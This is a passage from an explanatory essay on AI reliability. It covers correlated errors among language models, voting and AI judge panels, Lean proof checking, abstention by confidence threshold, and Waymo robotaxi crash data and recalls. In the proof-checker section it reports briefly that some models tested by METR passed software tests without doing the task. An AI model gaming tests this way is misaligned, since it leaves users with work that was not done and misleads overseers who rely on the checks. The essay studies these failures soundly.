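Flawed tests could explain part of that trend. If a question's answer key is wrong, two perfect models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a more recent exception to the trend. The errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated across 62 tasks (0.12), while those of the weaker models were strongly correlated (0.90).

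Stronger models can share a larger proportion of their errors and still fail together less often. If two models each have an error rate of p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong on a share of cases equal to

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose two models' error rates each fall from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Joint failures fall from 8.8% to 3.1% of cases, but each model now misses 62% of the other's errors, up from 44%. Joint failures therefore fall proportionally less than individual ones.

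Choosing a checker from another company may help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this kind of formula to study how often two open models accept the same false claim, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between model families than within them (0.26 against 0.36), but pairs from different families accepted the same false claim nearly as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). With another way of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they were related.

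A vote also can't produce a right answer that none of the models gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems. That caps any vote among them at 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which left room to improve, but a vote seldom selects the right answer when only one model gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

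When models vote on an answer, weaker members lower the accuracy. When Chen had three models of unequal quality vote on a hard test, the result was on average 10 percentage points below the best of the three. Among models of similar quality, however, a mixed group scored about 3 points higher than repeated attempts by the best one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose groups of five models whose responses to unrelated prompts were structured very differently. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of the same ability, a far smaller improvement than would be possible if the models' errors were independent.

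Panels of AI judges have the same limits. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and on 5.1% of items all nine were wrong. A company may gain very little by adding a sixth or seventh AI reviewer.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it checks each step of a proof instead of estimating whether the argument looks right. In Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program then rejects the proof unless every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, and theorems it has already checked.

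Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and only one is correct. A human or AI reviewer who accepts every correct proof and just 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 11, and 10 of those would be wrong. Lean would accept only the correct one. With Lean checking the proofs, a model that nearly always fails can be a reliable source of theorems, as long as it succeeds occasionally and someone can pay for the failed attempts. The user needs a high pass@k but no longer needs a high pass^k.

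This is why mathematicians can trust results such as the 2026 Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without trusting the AI that helped produce them. They still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant, because Lean can't check this. The hypothesis concerns where certain functions equal zero. If someone accidentally stated it only for a region where those functions are already known never to be zero, Lean would accept an easy proof, and the real question would remain open. Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the proof.

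The method needs a correct specification and a quick check. Software tests can run in seconds, but they often don't specify the task correctly. They cover only the cases their author thought of, and some of the models METR tested found ways to pass without doing the task. A tactful letter to a grieving client has neither a correct specification nor a quick check.

When answers can't be checked exactly, reviewing them can introduce errors as well as remove them. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a *rescue* and the opposite a *regression*. Suppose a vote gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a reviewing model then makes 8 rescues and 6 regressions. Accuracy rises to 82%, but six people who would have received a right answer now get a wrong one. The paper tested extra reasoning, programs and second models on competition mathematics.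 A second model could improve a weaker one's answers, but the results didn't show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid failures by not answering when its confidence is low, usually below a set threshold. A higher threshold normally raises accuracy on the questions the system answers but lowers *coverage*, the share of questions it answers.

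A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions. It reports 95% confidence on 600 of them, 80% on 300 and 40% on 100, and it is right exactly that often in each group.

| Answers only if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 150 | 85% |
| 80% | 90% | 90 | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 30 | 95% |

Using a confidence threshold to decide which questions a model answers works only because the model's confidence tends to be higher on questions it is more likely to get right. If its confidence were 85% on every question, any threshold would make it answer either all of them or none.

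Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. If the model's confidence scores for the same three groups were 99%, 97% and 90%, a threshold of 95% would let through 900 answers, 90 of them wrong. A company can correct this by comparing past confidence scores with results and relabelling the scores to match. Relabelling can't repair poor discrimination, because two questions with the same score would still share a score afterwards. This is a serious limitation for most of the newer models on the Princeton study's customer service tasks.

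Chen measured how much the benefit of passing questions to a second model depends on discrimination. The small model GPT-5 nano answered each question five times and passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. The agreement among its answers had a discrimination score of 0.90, and the pair was 12 percentage points more accurate than if the same budget had been spent passing on questions at random. When Chen added enough noise to the signal to lower its discrimination to 0.51, almost pure chance, the advantage fell to about 1 point.

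Checking whether repeated attempts agree does little to catch the failures that voting can't fix. Suppose the two models in the first table answer only when three attempts all agree. The model with independent errors then gets 0.14% of its answers wrong and declines 27% of the questions. The model that always fails on 5% of questions still gets 5.8% of its answers wrong, because its three attempts agree on all of those questions.

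Declining to answer also moves work to someone else. If the model in the 95% row declines 400 questions a day, a company needs people who can answer them. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, those people will be left mostly with the hard cases.

### What robotaxis have achieved

A company can also limit the conditions in which a system operates and fix failures as they appear. Self-driving cars have the longest record of this approach. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers only in certain cities, and the company regularly publishes comparisons with human drivers in those cities.

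Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) through June 2026. The company counts crashes regardless of fault. The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash.

| Crashes with injuries | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
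| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Even the smallest improvement in the table is large. But rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth of the total expected from human drivers.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires some judgement. Waymo leaves freeways out of the figures for human drivers, adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't make this last correction for serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage there. Waymo did the analysis itself, but other researchers can download the crash reports it used.

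In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its robotaxis (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall of this kind usually means a change to the software. One recall was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

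California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways days earlier. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state said three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected to the closed lanes.

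Self-driving systems can have jagged capabilities. A system can have far fewer serious crashes than people and still fail in situations that most human drivers find easy, such as recognising a row of cones or a police officer's raised hand.

### Whether the two can coexist

So far, the average performance of Waymo's cars has affected the number of injuries much more than their odd failures have. Even if all 11 entries into closed lanes had caused a serious crash, the cars would still have had about 44 fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Banning them everywhere because they entered closed lanes would probably lead to more injuries.

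That calculation doesn't account for how many people a crash hits. A car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could hit a whole road crew, and Waymo's figures would count that as one crash. It also leaves out the danger to workers who never chose to ride in a robotaxi. And since the human benchmark excludes freeways, a good record on city streets is weak evidence about safety on freeways.

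California took the cars off freeways but let them keep driving on the streets where their record is strongest, so it didn't have to accept or reject them as a whole. Rare failures are easier to accept alongside a good average when a regulator can quickly bar a system from the conditions that cause them. This would be much harder with police hand signals, which a car may encounter on any street.

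Repairs don't always work the first time. Waymo recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It also updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. A year later, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update didn't eliminate the problem, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it failed, since the cars may also have met more school buses that year.

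### When every car has the same fault

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, while human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 1,000 drivers each pass a closed lane every night, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of entering it. About one enters per night, and a night with more than five is very rare. Now suppose 1,000 robotaxis stay out of closed lanes except on one night in 1,000, when road crews everywhere use a new kind of sign and every car enters. The average is still one per night, but emergency services that can handle one such incident a night may not be able to handle 1,000 at once.

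Sharing software also has a large advantage. One successful update fixes every car, whereas 1,000 human drivers would each have to learn to recognise the new sign. A company can also take the whole fleet off freeways at once.

A bad update can spread just as quickly, so a cautious company tries it on a few cars first. This catches common faults but not rare ones. If each car makes 25 trips a day, a fault that affects one trip in a million will take more than two years, on average, to appear in a trial with 50 cars. Once all 4,488 cars have the update, the fault will take about nine days to appear.
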